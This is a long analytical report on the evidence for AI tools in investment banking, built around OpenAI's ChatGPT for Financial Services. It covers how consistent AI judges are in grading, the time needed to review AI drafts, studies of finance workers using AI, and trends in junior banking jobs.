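In the same study, scores depended heavily on which model gave them. All the judges used the same rubric and were told to act as a managing director at an investment bank. For the same harness presentations, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave an average score of 75.5 and Qwen3.8-27B gave 93.4. Three of the judges would have sent nine or ten of the 17 presentations to a client unchanged, while Sonnet, Opus and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Pro would have sent none. Gibert and colleagues attribute 59% of the variation in these scores to the judge and 14% to the presentation.

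Scores vary even with a single judge. When Opus graded the same files twice, its average rose from 75.8 to 77.8, and individual scores moved by more. The researchers estimated that a change in one presentation's score has to be roughly eight points before it probably means something. That is 1.96 times the standard deviation of the differences between two gradings, which was about four points. A five-point gain on one pitchbook may therefore be noise.

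When Sonnet graded the same set of presentations again five days later, under slightly different settings, the average score fell from 86.8 to 73.8, and the number it rated ready to send without changes fell from five to none. Gibert and colleagues couldn't identify the cause.

Judges are better at spotting large improvements. All eight judges in the wider study scored the system 6 to 14 points higher after six rounds of development. They disagreed much more about which finished presentations were best. No banker rated the presentations, so we can't tell from the study which judge was right. BankerToolBench's grading is better supported, because Lau and colleagues compared their grader with people, and the benchmark's rubrics divide the work into about 150 narrow checks instead of eight broad ones.

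Changing the grader removes that advantage. The AI developer MiniMax later ran BankerToolBench with different harnesses and one of its own models as the judge, so its results can't be added to the table above. Vals AI has also replaced its Excel test with a version that uses a newer judge. A bank comparing two products should have the same judge grade both sets of work more than once, and ask its own bankers to grade a sample.

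### First drafts and the time needed to check them

A banker might object that these tests ask too much, since senior colleagues expect to correct a junior's first draft. Lau and colleagues don't report how a junior banker's first attempt would score on their rubrics, so it's unclear how far GPT-5.4's score of 58 falls below a person's. Some of the errors are also trivial to fix. For example, one presentation lost marks because the agent used Netflix's red where the bank's style called for blue.

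Suppliers of AI tools have adopted this lower standard. In a customer story on OpenAI's website, Englander of Model ML says that output is "ready for real work" when the user can start reviewing it. The numbers must be traceable, the workbook must recalculate and the slides must be editable. This is a sensible definition of a good draft, but it doesn't cover how long the review will take.

Finding a mistake can take as long as doing the work. If a valuation contains only typed numbers rather than formulas, a reviewer has to rebuild much of the model to learn why the answer is $174.7 billion. An invented trial result is worse, since the reviewer may search for a source that doesn't exist. The wrong shade on a slide, by contrast, is easy to see. In Lau and colleagues' survey of 129 bankers, 78% said that the AI tools they had used made too many errors, and 66% complained about the amount of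 manual review.

A rough calculation shows how much the time saved by an AI draft depends on review time. Suppose a task takes five hours from scratch, the average in BankerToolBench, and the drafts follow TokenFeed's shares for the spring models. If a banker redoes the unusable 27% in five hours, repairs the 41% that need major rework in three, and finishes the rest in one, the work after review averages 0.27 × 5 + 0.41 × 3 + 0.32 × 1, or 2.9 hours. With a one-hour review, the AI draft saves about an hour in total. With a three-hour review, the banker would have been faster without the draft. The break-even point is a review of 2.1 hours.

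The repair times are guesses, and newer models should produce fewer unusable drafts, but the calculation suggests that both sides are partly right. A draft that is far from ready for a client can still save time, as long as its faults are easy to find. Live formulas and precise citations could therefore be worth more to a bank than a slightly higher rubric score, because they shorten the review even when the model makes the same number of mistakes.

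Lau and colleagues timed people doing the tasks from scratch but did not time them reviewing and repairing the AI's versions. A bank could measure this in a small trial by giving some bankers an AI draft and others an empty workbook, then timing both groups until the same reviewer, who isn't told which work began with an AI draft, accepts the result.

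## Evidence from AI use by finance workers

No independent study of ChatGPT for Financial Services appears to have been published by late November 2026, less than three months after the launch. The closest evidence comes from people in finance and similar jobs who used other AI tools, often built on much weaker models than GPT-6 Astra.

How much this evidence can prove depends on what it compares. In an experiment, researchers randomly choose who works with AI, so a large difference between the groups is probably due to AI. An observational study compares people or firms that adopted AI with others that didn't. It can cover thousands of pieces of real work, but the adopters may have been better or busier to begin with. Banks and suppliers also publish figures about themselves, which can show how many employees use a tool but rarely how the same employees would have done without it.

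### Experiments on similar tasks

*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) describes an influential experiment with management consultants, whose work overlaps with that of bankers. When asked to come up with new products, consultants with AI completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work of more than 40% higher quality than those without it. But they did significantly worse than consultants without AI on a business problem that involved analysing figures and customer interviews. A pitchbook needs both ideas and analysis, so an average gain across all of a banker's tasks could hide worse work on the valuation. Today's models are much better at analysis, but a bank would still learn more from testing each kind of task separately.

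Few experiments show what happens to the time that AI saves. In *Human, AI, or both?*, Khajehpour and Pina (2026) gave a standard economics consulting task to 11 groups of management students and compared work by people, by ChatGPT and by the two together. ChatGPT cut drafting and formatting time by about 40% on average, but other work took up most of the time saved. The sample was small, and the students were not working for real clients.

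The research review *AI and jobs* (2025) finds that laboratory experiments are better at isolating a cause, while field experiments are better at showing how people behave at work. A bank could get some of both advantages by borrowing the design of *Efficacy of AI RAG Tools for Complex Information Extraction* (Botti, Haberkorn and colleagues, 2025). In that study, analysts found and classified information in thousands of pages of public disclosures from the world's most important banks. The researchers assigned tasks at random and compared each analyst's work under different conditions, so one unusually fast person could not distort the result. A bank could therefore learn something from a test with only a dozen bankers.

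### Equity analysts whose data platform added AI

The closest published parallel to OpenAI's product is Mercury (unrelated to OpenAI's Project Mercury), an AI system that FactSet added to its financial data platform in December 2023. It answers questions in ordinary language, draws charts, and helps assemble pitchbooks from FactSet's data. Existing subscribers got it at no extra cost, so many analysts gained access on a date they hadn't chosen.

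Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, used that date to study research reports from 413 teams of US analysts at 21 brokerages. Their sample pairs each report with each company it covers, which gives 46,853 observations between January 2022 and October 2024. They estimated the effect as

(change in reports that cite FactSet) − (change in reports that don't).

Xue and colleagues used a difference-in-differences method to compare reports that cited FactSet with reports that didn't, adjusting for the analyst, the company, the brokerage and the date. The number of distinct sources rose from about 19 to 24 in the FactSet reports and hardly changed in the others, so the effect was about five sources, or 26%. The FactSet reports also covered 24% more topics and used 21% more analytical methods, and more of them came out within three days of a company's results.

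The earnings forecasts got worse, however. Xue and colleagues scored each forecast as (m − e) / s, where e is the analyst's error, m is the median error of analysts who recently covered the same company, and s is the standard deviation of those analysts' errors. If the median error is 10 cents a share and the standard deviation is 5 cents, an analyst who is wrong by 8 cents scores 0.4. After Mercury arrived, scores for FactSet reports fell by 0.157 relative to the others, which would add about 0.8 cents to the error in this example. An earlier study of tired analysts found that scores fell by 0.225 with each further forecast they made in a day. Investors also reacted less to the FactSet reports, with abnormal trading around publication down by about a fifth of its average level.

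Almost all the loss of accuracy was among analysts who covered many companies, worked in small teams, or revised forecasts for several companies on the same day. Analysts with more time showed little or no loss. Xue and colleagues conclude that Mercury gave busy analysts more evidence, some of it contradictory, than they could weigh properly.

To check that the evidence itself hadn't become worse, they trained a machine-learning program to forecast earnings from the same reports. It was slightly more accurate than the analysts, and its accuracy did not fall after Mercury arrived. This gives some support to their explanation, but the program also used company accounts and other analysts' recent forecasts, so it could have stayed accurate even if the extra material in the reports was poor.

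A bigger weakness is that Xue and colleagues could see which reports cited FactSet but not which analysts had used Mercury. The share of reports citing FactSet rose from about a quarter to nearly half, so the later group included many new users. The researchers found no similar changes among reports that cited Bloomberg, Refinitiv or Capital IQ, so an industry-wide trend is an unlikely cause. They also argue that misclassified reports should make their estimates too small. This is true if the mistakes are random, but not if the analysts who switched to FactSet were also becoming busier.

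The study is still a useful warning for OpenAI's customers, since an analyst in results season or a junior banker on three live deals has the kind of workload that was associated with worse forecasts. Xue and colleagues suggest building tools that rank and reconcile conflicting evidence instead of returning more of it. GPT-6 Astra is probably much better at that than the models of 2024, but a bank should check by comparing its analysts' forecasts before and after adopting it.

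### More favourable results

Shanthikumar and Yoo, in *Beyond Automation*, found that analysts at investment banks that had invested in AI updated their forecasts sooner after companies filed annual reports, especially once US filings became easier for computers to read. Their forecasts were also bolder and of higher quality, particularly for companies where private information mattered and analysts could get it. The analysts took part in more earnings calls and began to cover new companies and industries. Shanthikumar and Yoo, who also interviewed analysts, think that AI took over some of the reading and left analysts more time to get information from people.

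The study found similar results for the launch of AskResearchGPT, Morgan Stanley's in-house AI research tool. This is the part of the study most relevant to OpenAI's product, which Morgan Stanley helped design. But banks choose whether to invest in AI, and those that do may also hire better analysts or give them more support. AI investment can also include much besides chatbots.

The two studies may be compatible. Analysts whose bank gives them spare time can use it to question a company's managers, while those who cover too many companies have more to read. If so, how a bank uses its analysts' time would matter as much as the software.

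Outside the banks, AI led to more investment research but made each article less influential. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The AI Content Problem* describes a study of about 76,000 articles on Seeking Alpha, a website where members of the public publish investment analysis. The share of articles with signs of AI writing rose from 1.6% to 13.5% after ChatGPT appeared, then fell steeply when the site banned AI in 2023. Authors who adopted AI published 33.1% more articles than those who didn't. This difference reversed sharply after the ban, which makes it more likely that AI caused it.

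Trading rose by 15.6% in the ten minutes after a person's article appeared on Seeking Alpha, compared with 8.0% after an AI-assisted one. AI-assisted articles by people with at least 18 months' experience on the site moved the market more than those by newcomers. Coverage also grew from roughly 40% of companies to about 47% at the peak of AI use, and shares became easier to trade. The study relied on AI-detection software, which can misjudge who wrote an article, and Seeking Alpha has no supervisor who must approve each article. Still, a bank might gain more by using AI to cover small companies it now ignores than to write a longer report on Apple.

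### Accountants and the value of experience

Choi and Xie surveyed 277 accountants, whose work is more routine, and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions at 79 small and medium-sized companies, with help from a maker of AI accounting software. CFO Brew (2025) reported that accountants who used generative AI handled 55% more clients a week and closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner. They also moved 8.5% of their time, or about three and a half hours in a 40-hour week, from routine work to more demanding tasks.

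The 55% is less impressive than it sounds, because the number of separate clients did not differ significantly. The accountants may have dealt with the same clients more often. Those clients may have been happier, but a firm that charges a fixed fee per client would not have earned more. Accountants who adopt AI early may also be more efficient even without it.

Experienced accountants benefited most from AI. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, they stepped in when the software was unsure, while junior staff often accepted answers it had marked as uncertain. Some less experienced accountants used too few of the suggestions, though, according to CFO Dive. Experience matters here because OpenAI wants new interns to use ChatGPT for Financial Services from their first day. A senior banker can often tell that a profit margin is wrong before opening the source, but an intern has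 not yet learned to do this.

### Figures from Morgan Stanley and other large banks

Morgan Stanley has worked with OpenAI since 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and launched its first generative AI tool in September 2023, according to Kell's *How bottom-line focused financial firms are finding ROI in AI* (2026). Kell also gives figures from Bank of America and Citigroup. The Morgan Stanley figures below are from *Morgan Stanley uses AI evals to shape the future of financial services*, an undated OpenAI customer story about tools that ran on GPT-4.

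| Bank and figure | Who reported it | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley: over 98% of financial advisor teams use its AI assistant | Morgan Stanley and OpenAI | Nothing |
| Morgan Stanley: access to documents up from 20% to 80% | Morgan Stanley and OpenAI | An earlier level, not dated or defined |
| Bank of America: 90% of employees use its internal assistant | Bank of America | Nothing |
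| Bank of America: customer service calls nearly a minute shorter | Bank of America | Average call length, not given |
| Citigroup: 87% of employees have adopted its document tool, with 65 million AI interactions | Citigroup | Nothing |

*From Kell and OpenAI.*

Most of these figures count users. Morgan Stanley might count a team as using the assistant even if only one member does. The bank doesn't explain what the rise from 20% to 80% measures. It could be the share of documents that advisors can search or the share of searches that succeed. An executive also said that the system went from answering 7,000 questions to answering any question from 100,000 documents. That expands what someone can look up in the bank's research, but it doesn't show how often the answers are right.

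Only Bank of America's figure for calls in the table measures time. More than 18,000 customer service staff have the tool. If each took 30 calls a day and saved a full minute on each, the bank would save 9,000 hours a day. Repeat calls from customers who first got a wrong answer would reduce the saving, so the bank would also need to count those calls. The bank also uses AI to help investment bankers make pitchbooks, but Kell gives no figure for the time this saves.

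The number of interactions at Citigroup is a poor measure of AI use because an interaction could be a question about a merger contract or the translation of one sentence. Almazora (2026) reported in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* that UBS's AI agents produce thousands of alerts a day for financial advisors. The number of alerts is also a poor measure, since an advisor may ignore most of them.

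Ken Griffin, who runs the hedge fund Citadel and once described AI as garbage, said in May that agents were doing work in hours or days that had taken highly qualified staff weeks or months, according to eFinancialCareers. His change of mind is some evidence of progress, but he did not say how many projects were involved or how much work people had to redo.

### Uptake of OpenAI's product since September

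OpenAI has still not named any bank that uses the product, other than its two design partners. Morgan Stanley's published figures are all about earlier tools, mostly for financial advisors. In its customer story, OpenAI says the bank was extending its assistant to the institutional securities group, which includes its investment bankers, but gives no results for that group.

Evercore does not appear to have published any figures on its use of OpenAI's tools, and its accounts can't show whether they had an effect. Toulon (2026) reported in *Evercore will very probably pay $1.2m+ this year* that revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12% higher than a year earlier. The number of employees also grew by about 12%, from 2,525 to 2,835, so quarterly revenue per employee hardly changed. Over the first nine months, revenue rose by 38%, much faster than the number of employees. The merger market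 can easily produce swings of that size, and ChatGPT for Financial Services went on sale only three weeks before the quarter ended.

OpenAI has other financial customers that could adopt the product. FF News named the private equity firms EQT and Permira, where almost all employees use OpenAI's tools, and reported that LSEG planned to give ChatGPT Enterprise to 4,000 staff. These firms have already completed much of the security review a new customer would need. But they are not investment banks, and the figures come from announcements that promote OpenAI's business.

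Banks also spread their work among suppliers. OpenAI's models powered about half of the AI uses that the world's largest banks had disclosed in mid-2024, but about a third by the end of 2025, according to Banking Exchange's *Banks Reduce Reliance on OpenAI Models, Analysis Reveals*. The data comes from Evident, a firm that tracks AI in banking, and covers only what banks choose to reveal. OpenAI's share may also fall even as a bank uses its models more. Morgan Stanley, which helped design OpenAI's product, also works with Anthropic and xAI.

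### From hours saved to revenue

Kumaresan's *OpenAI Survey Shows Major Productivity Surge Among Customers* describes an OpenAI survey of 9,000 workers at about 100 organisations. Many reported that AI saved them 40 to 60 minutes a day, and heavy users reported saving more than ten hours a week. These figures are the workers' own estimates. People who find a tool useful are also likely to use it more, so the heavy users' savings don't show how much time a reluctant colleague would save.

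Such estimates can also miss the time others spend checking. Suppose AI saves a junior banker two hours on a valuation, but a vice president needs an extra hour to review it. The bank saves an hour overall, but it loses $50 if the junior's time costs $100 an hour and the vice president's costs $250. The junior would truthfully report saving two hours. A useful survey would therefore ask everyone who worked on the valuation.

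A satirical TokenFeed article about the Spanish bank BBVA repeated a claim that ChatGPT saves the bank's employees three hours a week each. Across the 100,000 employees who reportedly use it, that would be 300,000 hours a week, or the work of 7,500 people with 40-hour weeks. A saving that large should eventually show up in the bank's costs, the number of customers it serves or the hours its staff work. Without data on any of these, it is hard to tell whether employees are saving three hours or just feel that they are.

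In August, OpenAI published a 69-page report on business customers that found no significant link between revenue per employee and how much employees used ChatGPT. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question*, pointed out that the revenue figures date from before the customers began using ChatGPT. The figures can show whether productive companies went on to use it more, but not whether it made anyone more productive. Three of the report's five authors work for OpenAI, and the other two are academics whom it paid as contractors. The report also found that employees early in their careers sent the most messages and senior executives the fewest, so the people who decide whether ChatGPT is worth its price may have the least experience with it.

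A broader survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries found only modest effects on productivity over three years, according to AI News (2026). The survey covered many industries, and much of the period came before AI agents could do long tasks, so its results may be a poor guide to what happens at a bank that adopts GPT-6 Astra now.

Revenue is an especially awkward measure of AI's benefits in investment banking. A team that makes pitchbooks in half the time can pitch to twice as many clients, but those clients won't necessarily do more deals. If every bank pitches more, each may win about as many deals as before, and clients would get most of the benefit through better advice or lower fees. A bank could still win deals from slower competitors, at least until they buy similar tools.

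Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, told investors it was "a bad idea" to expect AI to improve a bank's efficiency ratio, which measures costs as a share of revenue. Evident's *Fat bill coming* links the remark to the rising cost of AI agents, which use more computing power as they take on longer tasks. Suppose a hypothetical bank pays $300 a month for each banker's AI use and values the banker's time at $100 an hour. If AI saved each banker three hours a month, the time saved would be worth as much as the AI costs. But the bank would have to turn those hours into more revenue or lower costs elsewhere to improve its efficiency ratio.

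## Evidence on junior banking jobs

A bank that saves hours with AI can cut costs by employing fewer people. Junior bankers are the most likely to lose their jobs, because the software does so much of their work. The bank could also keep them and give them more to do. Employment figures for 2026 give some idea of which is happening, but they can't show the effect of ChatGPT for Financial Services, which went on sale only in September. US banks usually choose summer interns more than a year ahead and hire most of their full-time analysts from those interns. The first full-time class whose size the product could noticeably affect will therefore probably start in 2029.

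### What OpenAI and the banks expect

When reporters asked about junior hiring at the launch, Nick Turley spoke of making each employee more productive, which a bank could do with the same number of employees or with fewer. He also said that analysts and bankers work 100 hours a week, 凤凰网 reported. OpenAI has little reason to predict job losses among the people it wants to use the product.

In the Newsweek opinion piece *Wall Street’s AI strategy could destroy its leadership pipeline*, Adams (2026) argues that the right response to analysts who become twice as productive is "I'll hire twice as many analysts". Taken literally, a bank would then need four times as much work for its analysts to do, because twice as many people would each produce twice as much. Adams is arguing against the chief executive of an unnamed investment bank, who said that Claude and Rogo, an AI tool for finance, now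 do most of an analyst's tasks faster and more accurately, and concluded that banks need fewer analysts.

Fortune's *Banks lay groundwork for mass workforce cuts as AI takes hold* (2026) quotes Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase, who said in December 2025 that AI "will eliminate jobs", and Jane Fraser of Citigroup, who said some jobs "will no longer be required". John Waldron, the president of Goldman Sachs, called employees a "human assembly line". These remarks are about bank staff in general, and none includes a figure for junior bankers. C.S. Venkatakrishnan, who runs Barclays, said AI was making the bank more efficient without putting jobs at risk, but he was talking about software that monitors customer service calls.

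Chris Churchman, a Goldman Sachs partner who runs the bank's digital platform for institutional clients, worries more about what juniors will learn. He fears that bankers may lose the ability to reason from first principles if models do the analysis, according to 凤凰网's *高盛合伙人警告：华尔街普及AI或削弱金融从业者思考能力* (2026). If he is right, a bank could end up with worse senior bankers even if it cuts no junior jobs.

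### How demand changes the outcome

In an invented example, a team of 12 juniors makes 240 pitchbooks a year, each taking 150 hours of junior time. Each junior works 3,000 hours a year, or about 60 a week. AI then cuts the time per pitchbook to 100 hours, including checking.

| | Pitchbooks a year | Hours per pitchbook | Juniors | Hours per junior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 240 | 150 | 12 | 3,000 |
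| AI, with no use for more pitches | 240 | 100 | 8 | 3,000 |
| AI, with 50% more pitches | 360 | 100 | 12 | 3,000 |
| AI, with shorter hours | 240 | 100 | 12 | 2,000 |
| No AI, and a third fewer pitches | 160 | 150 | 8 | 3,000 |

*Invented figures.*

Whether the bank keeps all 12 juniors depends on how much the 120 extra pitches would earn. Suppose the four juniors it could do without together cost $1 million a year, senior bankers' time on the extra pitches costs $1.2 million, and each successful pitch brings in a $3 million fee. In a busy market, one in 60 of the extra pitches might succeed. They would then earn $6 million and cost $2.2 million, so the bank would want to keep everyone. If only one in 300 succeeded, they would earn $1.2 million on average, and the bank would save money by cutting four posts.

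The bank could also let its juniors go home earlier. Turley's remark about 100-hour weeks suggests their hours could be cut, but a bank that pays fixed salaries would save money this way only if fewer people resigned.

The last row of the table shows why employment figures are hard to interpret. The team shrinks from 12 to eight without any AI, because clients want fewer pitches. Someone who saw only the number of juniors could not tell this case from the one in which AI replaced four of them.

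### Analyst classes and junior roles at large banks

Debasish Patnaik, who leads McKinsey's AI consulting arm, QuantumBlack, told Fortune that banks were cutting their classes of junior analysts by as much as two-thirds. He didn't name the banks or say how many had made cuts of that size. If all banks had classes of the same size and only one in ten cut its class by two-thirds while the rest made no cuts, the average cut would be less than 7%. McKinsey also sells AI advice to banks, so it benefits if they believe their competitors are moving fast. Patnaik expects classes to shrink but not disappear, and said banks find about 62% of their AI talent in those classes.

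Broader data show a much smaller change. Revelio Labs, a labour market data company, counted jobs at US banks using public employment records, including LinkedIn. 新浪财经's *美国银行业初级岗位数量减少 AI影响或正显现* (2026) reported that junior roles had fallen by nearly 5% since ChatGPT's launch in 2022, while mid-level and senior roles kept growing. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Citigroup all followed this pattern.

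Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs did not follow this pattern. Wells Fargo had fewer employees at both levels than in 2022, which looks more like general cost-cutting than AI doing juniors' work. Goldman Sachs had more at both levels. Because Goldman depends more on investment banking and trading than the other large banks, its growth is some evidence against a general collapse in junior investment banking jobs. Evercore's workforce has grown too, though its total doesn't show how many of the new employees were juniors.

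The banks dispute Revelio's findings. JPMorgan Chase said it could not verify them without knowing the data and definitions, and that its number of junior employees had been stable for three years. It also said counts of job advertisements can understate hiring, because a bank may fill several posts from one advertisement. LinkedIn data can understate it too, because people who have just started a job may not have updated their profiles. Bank of America told Sina Finance that it had hired more than 14,000 early-career employees in each of the past two years and expected to do the same in 2026.

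Most of those 14,000 are probably not investment bankers. In June, Bank of America was about to welcome 2,000 summer interns and 2,000 full-time recruits across eight lines of business, according to 董 in *全球大行正“达成共识”*. The rest of its early-career hires presumably include many people in branches, call centres and operations. Revelio's 5% and Patnaik's two-thirds could therefore both be right. If investment banking analysts made up 2% of a bank's junior staff, losing two-thirds of them would reduce the junior total by only 1.3%.

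Official statistics don't establish whether banks are hiring fewer junior staff. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes monthly employment for securities firms, but its category also covers fund managers, brokers and investment advisers, and the payroll count doesn't separate first-year analysts from managing directors. Growth in asset management could easily hide a fall in analyst hiring.

Even an accurate count of analysts can mislead if a bank changes how soon it promotes them. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Citi shortens its analyst program to two years* that Citigroup has made this change as banks compete with private equity firms for young staff. Suppose a bank hires 100 analysts a year and cuts its programme from three years to two. It will eventually have 200 analysts instead of 300, even though it hires as many graduates as before and has simply promoted some of them sooner. The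 number of new recruits each year is therefore a better measure of demand than the number of analysts.

### Announced cuts and the reasons banks give

Bill Winters, the chief executive of Standard Chartered, said his bank's job cuts were "not cost cutting" but the replacement of some "lower-value human capital" with investment. He later apologised. Crosman (2026) reported in *AI is starting to replace humans in operations, analyst jobs* that in July banks were freezing hiring in some areas as they introduced more AI. A hiring freeze affects juniors most, even if the bank doesn't single them out, because most people enter banking in junior roles.

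Statements like Winters's are weak evidence about causes, because investors may react better to a bank that says it is replacing work with software than to one that says business is poor. 赵 reported in *"替代低价值人力资本"！华尔街AI化提速，应届毕业生与AI抢饭碗* that industry observers suspected some banks of attributing ordinary cost-cutting to AI. A bank might also let a class shrink without mentioning AI, to avoid a public argument. Bank of America, for example, aims to keep its total headcount flat while it uses AI to become more efficient, so it could employ fewer people in some jobs without announcing cuts.

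Evidence of what juniors and applicants think comes mainly from interviews with a few of them. Andre Bonnick, a student at Warwick University in Britain, told Fortune that he might take a master's degree to give himself another year to apply. An investment banker in the United Arab Emirates, who had used Microsoft's Copilot to prepare a last-minute pitch, joked that he might not be needed in five to ten years. These accounts show that people are worried, but a survey of how many offers each bank made would be better evidence about hiring.

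### The 1.5 million missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, published a report on US office jobs. They found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than earlier growth would predict, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). The researchers compared actual employment of about 31.9 million with the roughly 33.4 million jobs expected if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued.

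White-collar employment is about 1.5 million jobs below the level its trend predicted. It has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, and the other 800,000 are jobs that employers never created. The researchers write that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place." The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period.

The estimate of missing jobs depends on the assumed growth trend. If white-collar employment would have grown 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 than before, the estimate would fall by about 230,000 jobs. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. The Burning Glass Institute is less cautious in its subtitle, where it states that AI "is narrowing the first rung of office careers".

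According to the report, in industries that use AI widely, the share of job postings at entry level was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it hardly changed in the economy as a whole. This is consistent with AI replacing entry-level work, but the average includes the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022, when many industries that use AI widely, such as technology, hired too many people.

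None of these figures is specific to banking either, because white-collar workers also include lawyers, programmers and administrators. The national total could fall even while banks hire more juniors, if software companies hire fewer.

### Separating AI from the deal market

Comparisons with 2022 are particularly difficult for investment banks because ChatGPT launched that November, eight months after the Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates. Banks had also recruited heavily during the merger boom of 2021. Higher rates reduce the number of deals because buyers borrow much of the money. In the leveraged buyout described earlier, each extra percentage point of interest on the $700 million of debt costs the company $7 million a year, so a fund can afford to pay less and the seller may refuse.

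Banks would probably have cut their junior classes after 2022 even without AI. Similarly, a strong market could hide the effect of AI, because a bank with many deals may keep people it would otherwise replace. Timothy Lee, who heads a business and finance society at Warwick, reportedly said that banks used to hire more when business was good but no longer need to. Testing his claim would take several years of data on each bank's deals and recruits.

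A better comparison is between workers in the same firm. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest US provider of payroll software. They adjusted for shocks to each firm, so if a company had a bad year, the adjustment should remove the part of the decline that affected all its jobs. After this adjustment, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed jobs. Experienced workers' employment remained stable.

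The decline was largest in jobs where AI automates the work instead of helping people do it, and it remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out technology firms. These findings are much stronger evidence that AI affects young workers than a fall in employment alone would be. Other causes are still possible, because companies under pressure may cut young office workers before other staff. The study also covers the whole economy, and AI could be either automating junior bankers' work or helping them do it.

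*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, tracks graduates by degree subject. For those with the degrees most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because they moved to lower-paying industries. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, by contrast, found that employers mainly adjusted the number of jobs rather than pay. The results are compatible if the remaining jobs pay as well as before and the graduates who miss out on them take lower-paying ones elsewhere.

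A similar study of banks could compare teams that received an AI tool early with teams that received it a year later. Suppose that in the early teams the number of juniors falls by 10% and the number of seniors rises by 2%, while in the later teams juniors fall by 4% and seniors rise by 1%. The estimated effect on juniors is

(−10 − 2) − (−4 − 1) = −7 percentage points.

Subtracting the change for seniors removes most of the effect of the deal market on each team. Subtracting the result for the later teams then removes the usual tendency of banks to cut juniors first. The estimate would be most reliable if the bank chose the early teams at random and counted juniors who moved between teams. Outsiders could try the same comparison with whole banks, but they would need to know when each bank started using ChatGPT for Financial Services.

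### Forecasts of job losses

In October 2025, Bloomberg revealed that OpenAI was paying former bankers to train its models. Experts told Fortune (2025) that the project did not necessarily mean a smaller workforce yet. By June 2026, about eight months later, Patnaik was speaking of classes cut by up to two-thirds. If he is right, some banks had smaller classes by then, though they must have planned them earlier.

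Job losses have so far been smaller than more alarming forecasts would suggest. In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. At a steady pace, that would mean losing about a tenth of the original number each year, whereas Revelio found a fall of less than 5% at US banks over almost four years. Amodei's deadline is still more than three years away, and the losses could come late, because models have improved a great deal since he spoke. But Fortune (2026) noted in June that he and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had softened their predictions.

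In September 2026, Anthropic described how the US job market might change under three levels of disruption. *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) says one possible outcome is the loss of a fifth of white-collar jobs in four years. By Burning Glass's count, that would be more than six million jobs, or four times the present shortfall.

McKinsey's Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Workforce in motion* that about 11 million US workers in declining occupations (between six and 16 million) may need to change jobs. They think the economy could create more jobs over ten years than automation replaces. More than 70% of the declining employment is in the lower-paid 40% of jobs, mainly in office support, retail and transport, so junior investment bankers aren't typical of these workers. The forecast is too broad to help a bank's recruiters much in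 deciding how many juniors to hire next year.

### How juniors learn when AI builds the models

Junior bankers learn partly by making mistakes. When the balance sheet doesn't balance in a buyout model they built by hand, they have to work out how debt, cash and profit are connected. If ChatGPT supplies a finished workbook, they can skip that step, and may then be worse at spotting errors in the next workbook. Checking is hard even for experienced bankers, some of whom overlooked missing formulas in BankerToolBench.

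Churchman, who helps lead Goldman's AI work in banking and markets, gave an example from trading. Junior traders answer clients' requests for prices while an experienced trader watches, and they learn to judge a trade by doing it. He said Goldman could certainly automate the task, but he wondered whether the bank would still produce senior traders who understood the business. Much of what those traders know is tacit. He called the possible loss of reasoning skills "cognitive atrophy", and *Goldman Sachs partner unveils 'real danger' in working with AI* (Tilo, 2026) also reports this warning. Churchman admitted that the bank hasn't worked out how to manage the change.

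His warning is plausible, but it is a prediction. Much junior work teaches very little, and an analyst who no longer spends the night correcting margins might learn more by attending a client meeting. Carissa Robb, a consultant and former TD Bank executive, argues that companies need new ways to combine apprenticeship with AI (Crosman, 2026, *When AI does entry-level work, how do rookies learn the ropes?*). A bank might, for instance, have new analysts build their first ten models by hand, then give them AI drafts with deliberate errors to find.

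Employers already seem to want more from beginners. Adams reports that the accounting and consulting firm PwC analysed 2.4 million US entry-level jobs. It found that those most exposed to AI were seven times as likely as the least exposed to require skills such as leadership, which employers used to expect of senior staff. Employers may still hire people who don't meet these requirements, but graduates can't easily acquire a senior banker's judgement before they get the job in which they would learn it.

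Smaller classes would also leave banks with fewer senior bankers about a decade later. If a bank hires 100 analysts a year and ten of them eventually become managing directors, a class of 33 would produce about three at the same rate. The bank could try to keep more of its juniors or hire senior people from competitors. Patnaik doubts that hiring from competitors would work, saying, "Senior judgment cannot be manufactured laterally." One bank might manage it, but if all banks cut their classes at once, there would be fewer experienced bankers to hire.

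Each bank nevertheless has an incentive to let others do the training, because many juniors leave soon after they become useful. A Citigroup executive complained to Rogelberg that it was "very unfortunate" that private equity firms interview bankers so early in their careers. The complaint also suggests that in October 2026 outside employers were still competing for young people whom banks had trained.

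A bank could find out fairly cheaply whether AI harms that training. It could give half of a new class of juniors the product on the first day and the other half after six months, then have both groups do the same valuation without AI at the end of the year. If the early users did worse, the bank would know that juniors used to learn during some of the time it had saved.

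## Rival products and the financial data companies

Anthropic had been selling a finance version of Claude for almost 14 months when OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Financial Services. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude for Financial Services* (2025), is dated 15 July, though Wheatley's report on OpenAI's launch dates the product to May 2025. VentureBeat's *Financial firms get a purpose-built Claude* called it essentially a special version of Claude for Enterprise, Anthropic's account for companies. OpenAI later adapted ChatGPT Work in much the same way. Both companies depend on the same data suppliers, and some of them also sell AI tools to bankers.

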